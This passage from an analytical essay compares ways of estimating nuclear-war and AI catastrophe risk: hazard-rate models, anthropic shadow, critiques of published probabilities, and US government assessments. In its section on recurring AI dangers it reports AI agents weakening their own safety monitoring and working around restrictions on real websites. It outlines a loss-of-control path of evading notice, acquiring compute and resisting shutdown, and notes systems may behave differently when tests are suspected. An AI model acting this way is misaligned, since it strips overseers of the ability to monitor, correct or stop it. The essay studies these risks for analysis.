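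Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) apply this formula to human extinction and comparable disasters in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They point out that long-term survival is possible only if the sum over all future time is finite, so the rate has to fall towards zero. A constant rate of 1% a year makes disaster certain eventually. If the rate starts at 1% and falls continuously at 2% a year, the sum is 0.01 ÷ 0.02 = 0.5, and the chance of disaster ever happening is 39%.

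They also argue that faster technological progress can lower the total. If the rate depends only on the level of technology, a society that passes through the dangerous levels twice as fast spends half as long at each. In the example above, shortening the ten dangerous years to five cuts the total from 39% to 30%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge two limits to this argument. First, bringing a transition forward does not reduce its risk if that risk is the same whenever it happens. Second, the argument holds only if everything that affects the rate speeds up together. In one of their examples, only the dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, and the chance of survival falls to zero. For AI, the argument for speed depends on whether safety work would keep pace.

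Nuclear risk also changes over time. Baum and colleagues describe nuclear war as starting when a state's inclination to use its weapons crosses a threshold, and both can change. Tension with a rival raises the inclination, while a hawkish government or a supply of low-yield weapons may lower the threshold. *How to Select Observers* (2020) assumes that the yearly chance of survival was lower in the early days of nuclear weapons than at other times. Hellman's own comparison with Russian roulette implies that each year of the war in Ukraine carries as much risk as fifteen pre-war years.

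A constant rate therefore represents analysts' uncertainty about when nuclear crises will happen. It no longer represents that uncertainty well once they have evidence about timing, as they did in 2022.

### How long to wait

A decision about AI can involve both recurring and one-time dangers. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching a superintelligence to risky heart surgery. The patient's disease carries a small daily risk of death that accumulates, while the operation carries a single large risk. A patient who waits may get a more skilful surgeon, but may also die before the operation.

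Bostrom cites a simple model by Binder (2021) that balances the two. If the launch comes after t years, and success would end the background danger, the chance of a good outcome is

exp(−background rate × t) × (1 − risk of the launch at time t).

It pays to wait for as long as the second factor is growing proportionally faster than the first is shrinking. Suppose the launch risk starts at 39% and falls at a continuous 5% a year. The best time to launch is when

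0.05 × launch risk ÷ (1 − launch risk) = background rate.

| Background rate | Best wait | Launch risk by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year | 3 years | 33% |
| 1% a year | 17 years | 17% |
| 0.1% a year | 60 years | 2% |

At a background rate of 1%, the chance of a good outcome is 61% if the launch is immediate, 70% if it is delayed by 17 years and 59% if it is delayed by 50.

Much of the disagreement about delay is over which background rate to use. Bostrom's paper considers only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average, so ordinary deaths alone make the rate roughly 2.5% a year. It assumes that a successful superintelligence could extend life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never, launching would lengthen the average life even at a risk of catastrophe of up to 97%. When Bostrom allows for waiting, the best delay is typically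 a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow.

Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would leave ordinary deaths out of the background danger, because they do not end the species. The background danger might then be 0.1% a year or less, and the best choice under the same formula would be to wait for decades.

### Does survival count as evidence?

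Years without a catastrophe can lower an estimate of its probability only if survival counts as evidence, and some researchers doubt that it always does. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that historical records systematically understate the frequency of disasters that would leave nobody to observe them. Baum and colleagues apply the same reasoning to nuclear war, and Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom applied it to the Brookhaven collider.

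In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom avoid the problem by using the ages of planets. If cosmic disasters often sterilised planets, most observers would live on planets that had formed early. They conclude from the Earth's age that such disasters strike a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years. This method doesn't work for nuclear war, because we have no other civilisations to compare ours with.

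Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, and it does not matter that we could not have had different evidence. Thomas tests this on an example from Ćirković and colleagues. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption in each period, and each eruption has a 90% chance of wiping out humanity. A surviving population will then have seen an eruption in only about one period in eleven:

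(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11.

The true chance is 5.5 times as high as the frequency in the record. But this calculation starts from a known chance of 50%, and real observers have to estimate the chance from the record. Their survival is evidence that eruptions are rare. A record of eleven periods with one eruption, which people survived, is about 72 times as probable if the chance of an eruption per period is 1/11 as if it is 1/2. The observers should therefore trust the frequency they see, at least when the record is long.

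Thomas also compares two studies of diet. A researcher who seeks out people aged 100 learns nothing about their diet from the fact that none of them died young. If the researcher had picked the same people at random in their youth, their survival would be good evidence for their diet. Thomas argues that we are in the same position as a Martian who studies Earth's history from outside, and who could plainly count our survival as evidence.

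The reply is persuasive but depends on a disputed premise. Some philosophers think the number of people who would exist under each hypothesis should affect how probable we consider it, but Thomas rejects this for ordinary estimates of chance. *How to Select Observers* also finds no selection effect in the basic case, because nobody picked out our world for having lasted. The dispute matters less for nuclear war, since most nuclear wars would leave survivors who could record them.

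Even if survival counts in full, the nuclear record is weak evidence. *Assessing The Uncertainty Of Nuclear Deterrence* (Steward, 2017) finds that the record is still consistent with one nuclear war every 100 years. At that rate, the chance of 66 years without one is 52%. Steward identifies three crises in which nuclear war was a credible threat: the Cuban missile crisis, the Yom Kippur War of 1973 and the Kargil War of 1999. If each had carried a 63% chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding it in all three would still have been 5%.

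### Which AI dangers recur?

| Danger | Does it recur? | What past cases can show |
|---|---|---|
| Crime with AI's help | Yes, often | How common and how costly it is |
| AI agents exceeding their instructions | Yes | How often the early steps of a loss of control occur |
| An epidemic that someone starts with AI's help | It could, but rarely | A little about attempts |
| People gradually handing decisions to AI | No, but it would take years | A trend, if somebody measures it |
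| Permanent loss of control | No | At most the early steps |

AI agents already produce incidents that analysts can count. Fortune reported that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. A few days later OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. Anthropic reported that month that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

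Hellman's chapter has a good example of how to use such cases. No Concorde had a fatal crash before July 2000, but Concorde's tyres failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of its tyre failures punctured a fuel tank. The fatal crash began with a tyre failure and a punctured tank, followed by a fire and the loss of the aircraft. Hellman thinks a probabilistic risk assessment could have led to the fleet being grounded before the crash.

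An agent that weakens its own monitoring might similarly have taken the first step towards a loss of control. It would still have to act unnoticed, gain access to more computers and resist attempts to shut it down. People can disagree about how close any case came to a loss of control, just as they can about how close the near misses of the Cold War came to nuclear war. Anthropic called the impact of its incidents minimal. OpenAI said that the agents in its two monitoring cases may just have been too persistent, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

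The comparison with Concorde does not hold for the later steps. The aircraft that crashed was of the same type as those whose tyres had failed, whereas a permanent loss of control would probably involve a more capable AI than any in the incidents so far. If, to use invented figures, there were 20 serious incidents a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a permanent loss of control, the rate of such losses would be 0.2% a year. If a new generation of AI raised that chance to 1 in 100, the rate would rise to 20%, even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

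Incidents still help people find and fix weak safeguards. But the raw count is hard to interpret because it also depends on how many agents are working and how much companies disclose. If the number of tasks rises tenfold and the share that go wrong halves, there will be five times as many incidents even though each task is safer.

The transition may also happen more than once, because several developers might each build an AI that could escape control. If five do so, each with an independent 10% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 41%. If they all use the same safety method, and it works either for all of them or for none, the chance is only 10%, and the first success would show that the method works. Early successes are weaker evidence if each new system is more capable than the last. Bostrom also notes that the transition may be a series of gradual advances rather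 than a single launch, in which case the formula for a changing rate describes it better.

### How soon a fitted rate goes out of date

The 2013 nuclear fault tree used false-alarm counts that were about thirty years old. The age of the counts was one of several reasons its results were uncertain. The warning systems still did much the same job, though, whereas AI data go out of date much sooner.

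In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that the time horizons of these systems on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. At that pace, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so an incident rate estimated from last year's incidents describes AI systems that could handle tasks only about a tenth as long as current systems can.

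Nobody has shown that danger grows in proportion to time horizons, and better safeguards could make it fall. But if the rate started at 1% a year and grew tenfold each year, the chance of disaster over the next two years would be 35%, while a model with a constant rate would give 2%. An analyst could not simply assume a steady trend either, because METR also estimated that month that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

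Hellman's defence of a constant rate is therefore much weaker for AI. He could not know when the next Cuban missile crisis would come, but AI analysts have good reason to expect more capable systems each year. They can estimate incident rates separately for each model and kind of task, and predict how those rates will change with the next model. They can check that prediction once the model is released, but they cannot do the same for a prediction about the final step to a permanent loss of control.

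## Is the probability of such catastrophes too uncertain to quantify?

Some critics think nobody should publish an estimate of the final step to catastrophe, because it can't be checked. The argument became public in October 2022, when Ukrainian troops were driving back the Russian army. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year at 16%. Tegmark (2022), in *Why I think there's a one-in-six chance of an imminent global nuclear war*, put the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia at one in six. According to Stein (2024), in *How impossible is the risk of nuclear escalation in Ukraine?*, the CIA that autumn put the chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon at 50%.

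Critics of such figures make four objections, which people often treat as one. They argue that there have been too few nuclear wars to calculate a frequency, that leaders' decisions are not random events, that the estimates vary too much to be useful, and that a number may carry more authority than the evidence behind it justifies.

### Too few wars to count

Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, argued that nuclear strikes are too rare for anyone to calculate their frequency, so turning that frequency into a probability is meaningless. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* reports and agrees with this argument. Stein likewise holds that an estimate is valid only with enough cases to form a distribution, and no conventional war has ever turned nuclear through miscalculation.

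Seth Baum, who helped build the 2013 fault tree for inadvertent nuclear war, replied that Podvig's argument applies to only one meaning of probability. Frequentists define probability as how often something happens over many repetitions, while Bayesians use it for a degree of belief, which they revise as evidence comes in. In Newsweek's *How can we predict a nuclear war*, the statistician Stephen Woodcock illustrates the difference with a coin that has been tossed but not yet seen. A frequentist can say only that it has landed on one side or the other, while a Bayesian can be 50% confident that it is heads.

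Baum's reply shows that a probability of nuclear war can be meaningful, but not that anyone has good grounds for a particular figure. Brookings accepts that Bayesian methods can help people adjust their own estimates, but sees no way to settle disagreements between them. It quotes the economist Alain Enthoven, who told an Air Force general that he had fought as many nuclear wars as the general.

Hellman has two partial answers. One is to treat each year since 1955 as a trial that ended without war, and to examine how close it came to war. We can learn more from a near miss, as in 1962, than from a quiet year, although historians disagree about how near that miss was. The other is to estimate only the rate of major crises. These have happened, so the estimate avoids Podvig's objection, but it leaves out the chance that a crisis ends in war.

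### Leaders are not coins

The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* objects to the coin comparison because each toss is independent of the last. It compares human decisions to loaded dice, and argues that nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because it had been so likely in 1962. Podvig's own analysis, in The Moscow Times (2022), relied on Russian doctrine and on the several steps that would have to come before a launch, which only the president can order. Western intelligence agencies had seen no sign of weapons being deployed, but outsiders would probably not detect the decision itself.

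These are good reasons not to treat each year as an independent toss of the same coin, but they do not rule out assigning a probability to a decision. Insurers estimate accident rates even though drivers choose how fast to drive. For an outside analyst, a decision that a president has already made in secret is much like Woodcock's covered coin.

A more serious difficulty is that leaders try to influence what analysts believe. Brookings points out that Russia gains bargaining power by making threats in public, while both sides may calm matters in private. Stein describes, for example, how a long telephone call between the top American and Russian generals reduced the tension in autumn 2022. Analysts who see only the threats may raise their estimates each time Russia repeats one. They can allow for private contacts, but have to guess how many there are.

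### What a rough estimate can settle

During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's estimate of the chance of war was more than thirty times McGeorge Bundy's. The middle 90% of the 2013 fault tree's results range from 0.02% to 7% a year, a factor of 350. Critics reasonably question whether such a wide range is useful.

Hellman replies that some questions need only a rough answer. He would accept a risk of 1 in 100 million a year, comparable to the risk of an asteroid causing human extinction, but not a risk of 1% a year. Even the bottom of the fault tree's range is 20,000 times the asteroid figure. So people who would accept only an asteroid-sized risk can conclude that the risk is too high without knowing where in the range it lies, as long as they trust the range. The range is much less useful to people who would accept 1% a year, because 1% falls inside it.

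Hellman and Cerf (2021), in *An existential discussion*, debated whether numbers are needed at all. Hellman began with two figures that nobody would defend. A risk of 1% a day would make nuclear war almost certain within a year, and with a risk of one in a million a year, deterrence could last for about a million years. If both are plainly wrong, we know that the probability lies somewhere between them. Hellman's narrower limits of 0.1% and 10% a year are easier to dispute.

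### False authority

Cerf agreed with Hellman that the risk is unacceptable, but thought that people would twist any estimate to support the conclusion they wanted. He preferred one of Hellman's analogies, in which a man in an explosive vest sits down beside you and explains that he isn't a suicide bomber, because the two buttons that set off the vest are in Washington and Moscow. You would still get away from him as fast as you could.

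Tegmark's estimate shows how a rough figure can come to look exact. Tegmark multiplied three judgements, 30% × 80% × 70%, and rounded the result to one in six. NV's *Swedish scientist estimates probability of global nuclear war at 17%* converted this back into 16.66%, and Brookings criticises the unrounded product, 16.8%, as overly precise. If each judgement could be ten percentage points too high or too low, the result could be anywhere from 8% to 29%.

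Words and analogies can also mislead. The man in the vest would be just as frightening if the buttons were a thousand times less likely to be pressed, so the story doesn't help us judge how much to give up to escape him. Even if any risk of global nuclear war is unacceptable, as Cerf says, no available policy eliminates the risk at once, and governments still have to choose between policies that reduce it by different amounts.

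### Decisions imply probabilities

People who refuse to estimate a probability usually still act as if they had one. In *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, the Johns Hopkins volume that contains Hellman's chapter, Scouras (2021) observes that the arguments for missile defences and for deep cuts in nuclear forces both depend on judging that deterrence is unreliable. Policymakers usually make that judgement by intuition. The volume examines how far historical cases, expert elicitation, probabilistic risk assessment and the theory of complex systems could improve on intuition.

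Stein says that the likelihood of nuclear escalation cannot be estimated, but then concludes that escalation through miscalculation was not a grave concern in the weeks before Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration, which amounts to calling its probability low. Stein also argues that leaders take more risks when they are losing, which implies that the danger was greater in autumn 2022 than in December 2024.

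Samotsvety made its forecast to help people with a decision of this kind. It put the chance of a nuclear weapon hitting London in the next one to three months at about 0.02%. Somebody who would otherwise live another 40 years, or 350,000 hours, and who would certainly die in such an attack, would lose 70 hours of life on average by staying in London. Samotsvety guessed that most readers would lose between 2 and 300 hours. If the risk were 2%, the 70 hours would become 7,000, or nearly ten months, and many more people would leave. Anybody who stays is therefore assuming that the risk is below some level, whether or not they have thought about it.

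Under this argument, a choice implies only that the person choosing assumes the probability is above or below some threshold, and that assumption may be wrong. The argument is a good reason to state the assumption openly, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

### Testing a relative claim

Brookings rejects absolute figures but accepts relative claims, such as that nuclear war is more likely today than it was yesterday. Modellers similarly hope to show which safeguard works best even if they cannot say how large the risk is. The 2013 fault tree's proposal to move missile submarines away from the other side's coast is a test of this hope.

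If both countries do this, the median risk falls by two-thirds in the version where leaders might believe a false alarm at any time, and by nine-tenths in the version where they would believe one only in a crisis. The starting risk differs threefold between the two versions, but in both, moving the submarines works better than lowering alert levels for half the time.

The comparison is reliable because the most doubtful input, the chance that a leader launches, affects the risk both before and after the move. If leaders were ten times less likely to launch than the model assumes, both in calm and in crisis, both risk estimates would fall tenfold and the proportional benefit would stay the same.

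The size of the benefit is less certain, because it also depends on how quickly staff can explain an alarm. Suppose the move gave American leaders 16 minutes to decide instead of 3. By the model's formula, if staff take 3.5 minutes on average to explain an alarm, the share of alarms still unexplained when leaders must decide falls from 42% to 1%, a reduction of about fortyfold. If staff take 10 minutes on average, the share falls from 74% to 20%, a reduction of less than fourfold.

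Relative reductions in risk are not enough to judge a measure that lowers one risk but raises another. For example, the fault tree leaves out a surprise attack by a country that only pretended to move its submarines. If moving submarines removed two-thirds of the risk of inadvertent war, that risk would fall by 4.7 percentage points a year at the top of the model's range, but by only about 0.013 points at the bottom. If the move also added 0.1 points to the risk of deliberate war, the total risk would still fall substantially at the top of the range, but it would rise at the bottom.

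Baum (2018) makes this argument about alert levels in *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War*. High alert may deter a deliberate attack, but it makes a mistaken launch easier, so the right level depends on the size of both effects. Disarmament involves a similar trade-off if nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but more destructive.

A relative result can also be uninformative. Baum describes a 1985 model by Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and J. E. Neu in which an American launch on a false alarm was far more likely than a failure to respond to a real attack. They acknowledged that they had chosen their inputs arbitrarily, so the comparison may mean nothing. The claim about submarines has better support, since missiles fired from further away take longer to arrive.

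Baum said in October 2022 that the probability of nuclear war would not become clear and that policy could proceed without it. This fits the 2018 argument if those policies have few dangerous side effects. Baum's Twitter threads that autumn covered both quantitative estimates and ways to reduce the risk, such as international condemnation of nuclear threats.

### Probabilities of extinction from AI

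In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar objections to AI. They object to governments basing policy on such forecasts, but not to using the forecasts in research or to help companies. Governments must be able to justify restrictions to the people they burden. For example, a government that limited the release of open AI models would need to explain the risk to everyone who benefits from them. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to support an estimate and find all of them inadequate.

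One way to estimate a probability is to use past frequencies. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which other drivers it uses for comparison, but that is accurate enough to sell insurance. For extinction from AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

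Another way to estimate a probability is to use a model. They accept that this works for asteroids, because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help to show how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies enough to destroy agriculture. Baum notes that even for asteroids the effect on people is highly uncertain, because nobody knows how well survivors would cope. There is no comparable physical theory for AI. Some researchers estimate when AI will match people by assuming that it needs as much computation as a human brain, but that doesn't show whether people would lose control of it.

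The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI specialists' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found mostly speculation of the kind anyone might offer.

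They also argue that a good record on other questions does not show whom to trust about rare events. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, reliably showing that this person is worse than a perfect forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

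Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare events. Their example requires so many questions because only one in a hundred concerns an event with a probability below 1%. Suppose a tournament asked only about unrelated events that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance, and a forecaster gave each a 1% chance. If the forecaster were right, the probability that none of 300 events would happen would be only 5%, so a few hundred questions would expose the habit. It would still be unclear whether skill at judging other rare events carries over to AI.

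### The replies

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends assigning probabilities to unique and rare events and using them in policy. Hickman argues that probabilities make it possible to see who has predicted AI progress accurately, and that they complement scenarios. That is a good defence of forecasting AI progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor also consider useful, but it does not show that anyone can forecast extinction.

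*P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, accuses them of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning. This criticism mostly misses their point, because they accept that unique events can have probabilities. They say existing estimates lack justification, and that this could change in principle.

A reader who commented on their essay made a better objection, asking how Narayanan and Kapoor could know that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, as they claim, if that risk is so uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. That is sensible for precautions that do little harm. But it rules out any policy that does more good than harm only if the risk is substantial, so for those policies it has the same effect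 as assuming a very low probability.

Another reader pointed out that the probability of an AI catastrophe has no natural baseline. Analysts can estimate the risk from asteroids assuming nobody tries to deflect one, but it is hard to define a future in which nobody works on AI safety, because making a system do what its users want is part of making a product that sells. As with the worst case in early 2020, analysts can partly avoid this problem by giving a separate probability for each policy, but they then need more estimates of the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

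In a later essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They urge institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence. Resilience fits their 2024 advice because it would be useful whether the risk of extinction is high or negligible.

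### Where nuclear war and AI differ

There is no observed frequency for nuclear war or extinction from AI, and well-informed people give very different estimates of both. But critics and defenders of nuclear estimates agree about much of the mechanism. They know that the weapons exist and roughly how a launch would happen, and they mostly disagree about what leaders would do. With AI, people also disagree about whether superintelligence is possible and whether it would try to escape control.

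That makes relative claims harder to support. A longer missile flight clearly gives staff more time to investigate a warning. But whether it would be better to confine an AI or to train it to have safe goals depends on how the AI would behave, which is one of the things people disagree about.

Developers can test AI systems repeatedly, while nobody can stage a hundred real nuclear crises to see how presidents respond. A developer can run the same AI agent thousands of times, with and without a safeguard, and count how often it breaks a rule. If the safeguard cuts the rate from 2% to 0.5%, the developer can use that measured relative effect without knowing the chance of extinction. But the effect may not hold for a more capable system, or for one that behaves differently in situations that look like tests.

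The burden of proof also falls on different sides in the two debates. Hellman asks those who rely on nuclear deterrence to show that its risk is acceptable, and doubts that anyone can responsibly bet humanity's existence on a strategy whose risk is unknown. Narayanan and Kapoor ask those who want to restrict AI to justify their estimates, because the restrictions would limit people's freedom. But AI development can also impose risks on people who never agreed to them, so more accurate probabilities would not settle which side should bear the burden.

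## Have governments used these models?

In 2008 Hellman proposed that "several prestigious scientific and engineering bodies" estimate how often nuclear deterrence fails. Congress eventually ordered a study, which the National Academies carried out, but their committee did not estimate the risk. US agencies told the committee that they judge the danger of nuclear war mainly from intelligence, war games and analysis of what adversaries want. They used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) mostly in their work on nuclear terrorism.

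### From Hellman's proposal to an act of Congress

In June 2008 Hellman began discussing the idea with James Scouras, then chief scientist of an office in the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which models the effects of nuclear weapons for the US military. Scouras credits Hellman's proposal with leading to the study. Section 1674 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020* (2019) required the Defense Department to commission the study. Congress asked whether a risk assessment framework "is applicable" to nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, what quantitative and other methods could contribute, and what assumptions about risk lay behind US strategy, but it did not ask how large the risk was.

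In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, Hellman (2020) asked the committee to go further by estimating the annual probability of a full-scale nuclear war, which he put at 0.3% to 3%, and saying what level would be acceptable. He argued that nobody can judge a reform without knowing the present risk, because a change that would be dangerous if the risk were one in a million a year might be highly desirable if it were 1%.

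The National Academies stressed that the committee's task covered methods of risk analysis and did not require an estimate, and the committee kept to that task. The 2023 report used only unclassified information. For a second phase, the committee held classified meetings over seven months, and the fullest public version of the resulting report came out in 2024.

The National Academies concluded in 2023 that there is little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war or nuclear terrorism. For some parts of the problem, expert judgement is often all that analysts have, so officials need to know where it came from and how it might be biased. The committee also thought that relative risks may be more useful to officials and easier to explain than absolute ones. But relative risks are not enough to judge the reforms Hellman had in mind, which may lower one risk and raise another.

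The committee was more hopeful about narrow questions, such as whether the communications that control nuclear forces work as intended, or how often a radiation detector at a border crossing misses its target. For nuclear war as a whole, the National Academies said the main difficulties of probabilistic risk assessment were identifying the scenarios, assessing their probabilities and consequences, and explaining the results to decision makers. Hellman's simpler method, which rules out figures that are clearly too high or too low, had not yet been widely tested.

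### What the agencies said they use

The 2024 report lists the methods that agencies described to the committee. The list is not exhaustive, and the committee did not judge how well the agencies used them.

| Agency | For nuclear war | For nuclear terrorism |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Council | Assessments driven by intelligence | Assessments driven by intelligence |
| National Intelligence Council | Structured techniques for analysing intelligence | The same |
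| Joint Staff | Intelligence, war games, analysis of adversaries' decisions | Exercises |
| Strategic Command | Its own assessment of deterrence, war games | |
| Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Models of weapon effects | |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | | PRA, being extended to attackers' intentions and abilities |
| Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | | PRA and several simpler methods |
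| FBI | | Rankings |

No agency described a probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear war. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency came closest with a set of models, some of them probabilistic, but these cover only what happens after someone has decided to use a weapon.

Nuclear terrorism suits PRA better because terrorists first have to obtain a weapon or the material for one. Analysts can split that effort into steps, and officials can pay for guards or detectors at particular steps. A government that already has nuclear weapons needs only to decide to use them, and the probability of that decision is harder to estimate than anything else in these models.

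The US government's most developed figures therefore probably concern the smaller danger. Hellman estimated in his submission that a nuclear terrorist attack would be unlikely to kill 100,000 people, whereas a full-scale war would probably kill more than a billion. Terrorism would then have to be at least 10,000 times as likely as war to cause as many deaths on average. Under the less extreme assumption that an attack would kill a million people and a war 100 million, terrorism would still have to be 100 times as likely.

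What agencies model also depends on what they are told to model. According to a National Academies committee, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's models cover blast and other immediate effects, but leave out political, economic and social ones. The human effects they include mostly concern whether troops could continue their missions. The agency's modellers were waiting for a requirement before filling the gaps. US forces must write a collateral damage estimate before they use conventional weapons, but the committee found that the requirement for nuclear weapons was narrower.

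Long-standing oversight rules keep US intelligence agencies from analysing how a foreign government's choices interact with American plans. An intelligence assessment may therefore describe what Russian leaders want but not how they would react to an American decision to raise alert levels. The National Academies argued that nobody can analyse the failure of deterrence without considering both sides, and found no government office able to analyse them together. Officials relied on their own judgement instead, often considering only the worst case or the most likely one. Hallett criticised a similar habit in British pandemic planning.

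### A daily assessment of deterrence

Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, has one of the few official tools for judging the risk of nuclear war. In the first half of 2020 it began a daily analysis called "risk of strategic deterrence failure". Its commander, Admiral Charles Richard, described this as "a formal estimate" of the risk, according to Defense News' *US Strategic Command now analyzes daily deterrence risks for all combatant commands*. In July 2020 he called the risk "currently low", according to Navy Times' *STRATCOM now doing daily deterrence risk analysis for all combatant commands* (2020).

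Twelve days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Richard (2022), in *Statement of Charles A. Richard, Commander, United States Strategic Command*, told the Senate that the Defense Department could no longer assume the risk was always low, particularly in a crisis.

The committee's 2024 report gives the fullest public description. Analysts prepare a separate assessment for each nuclear-armed adversary. They study its goals, psychology, culture, information and reasoning, and use material from the State and Treasury departments to judge how it sees actions such as sanctions. The commander sends a weekly summary to the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The President received at least two direct briefings early in the Ukraine crisis.

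The consultancy NSI (2021) modelled the same kind of risk, and its approach gives some idea of how such an analysis might work. It interviewed specialists to identify threats that could cause deterrence to fail, including an adversary's belief that holding back would do it more harm than good. The specialists disagreed about which attacks would threaten the survival of the United States.

Although Richard spoke of a formal estimate, the committee describes the tool as qualitative. A word such as "low" is hard to interpret when people assess the risk every day. A risk of 1 in 10,000 sounds low for a single day, but it would add up to 3.6% if it lasted a year. Hellman's 1% a year is about 1 in 36,000 a day. Richard and Hellman could therefore have agreed about the size of the risk in July 2020, even though Richard called it low and Hellman calls it unacceptable.

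Defense Department planning documents also limit the assessment to threats that nuclear-armed adversaries pose to vital US interests. This excludes minor conflicts, new technologies such as cyber weapons and AI, and inadvertent or accidental launches, including the launch on a false alarm that Barrett, Baum and Hostetler modelled in 2013.

The committee thought Strategic Command's assessment focused on adversaries' reasoning and gave too little attention to how each side's moves affect the other's. Few outsiders could point out such weaknesses. Other agencies either dismissed this assessment and the DHS assessment of nuclear terrorism or did not know about them. The committee's one recommendation on methods was that Strategic Command share its assessment more widely within the government. It also thought outside experts could review the general method while the sources stayed secret.

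### Risk analysis at the conference table

Baum tried to interest governments directly by speaking at a December 2014 conference in Vienna on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, where the audience included representatives of 158 governments. One point of the talk, according to *January Newsletter* (Baum 2015), was that the average person is more likely to die from nuclear war than in a car crash.

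That is an absolute claim, and whether it is true depends on the disputed probabilities. Road accidents kill roughly 1.2 million people a year worldwide. A war that killed a billion people would cause as many deaths a year on average if its annual probability were 0.12%. Baum's comparison is right at the 2013 fault tree's median of 0.9%, but at the bottom of that model's range, 0.02%, false alarms alone would cause far fewer deaths on average than road accidents do.

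By 2018 Baum had concluded that seven decades of research on the risk of nuclear war had "largely failed to inform" decisions about disarmament and alert levels. Diplomats argue about parts of the risk without putting them together. Supporters of rapid disarmament stress how destructive a nuclear war would be, while their opponents stress how many wars nuclear weapons prevent. Both may be right, and which policy is safer depends on the size of each effect. In an invented example, major wars happen once in 50 years and kill 50 million people each without nuclear weapons, but happen once in 500 years and kill a billion each with them. That averages one million deaths a year without nuclear weapons and two million with them, so disarmament would be safer. If nuclear weapons made wars 40 times rarer instead of ten times, keeping them would be safer.

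Baum gives three reasons for the lack of influence. Nuclear war is hard to quantify, few people have studied it, and officials have rarely asked for the results. Baum considers the third the main obstacle and advises analysts to do outreach before more research. Some analysts also assume that leaders think the way analysts do. Baum quotes a 1995 paper in which one adviser tells a President there is a 20% chance that an attack is under way, another says 30%, and the President weights them equally to get 25%. Baum sees no apparent connection between this calculation and how presidents make decisions.

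Later events support Baum only in part. The 2019 law shows that outsiders can create some demand. But when the government urgently wanted advice in 2022, officials took Strategic Command's qualitative assessment to the President. He would have learned little about the following week from a published range of 0.02% to 7% a year, averaged over calm and crisis. Besides any lack of interest, a further obstacle was that the published models did not estimate the short-term risk that leaders wanted to know.

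In 2022 Congress also ordered a wider assessment of global catastrophic risks, which RAND produced for DHS. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) covers nuclear war, severe pandemics, AI, climate change, asteroids and comets, and supervolcanoes. It considers how AI could make the other dangers worse, including war and pandemics, and whether people could lose power to AI systems. This overlap makes it harder to calculate a total risk. A pandemic that somebody starts with AI's help belongs under both AI and pandemics, so analysts could count it twice or leave it out of both.

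### How reactor regulators kept the method and dropped the number

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study had a hostile reception too, yet regulators now use its method routinely. After members of Congress complained about the study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group reported in 1978 that fault trees and event trees were sound and that the Commission should use them more. But it thought the study had greatly understated its uncertainty and that the executive summary summarized the contents poorly. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall accident risk reliable.

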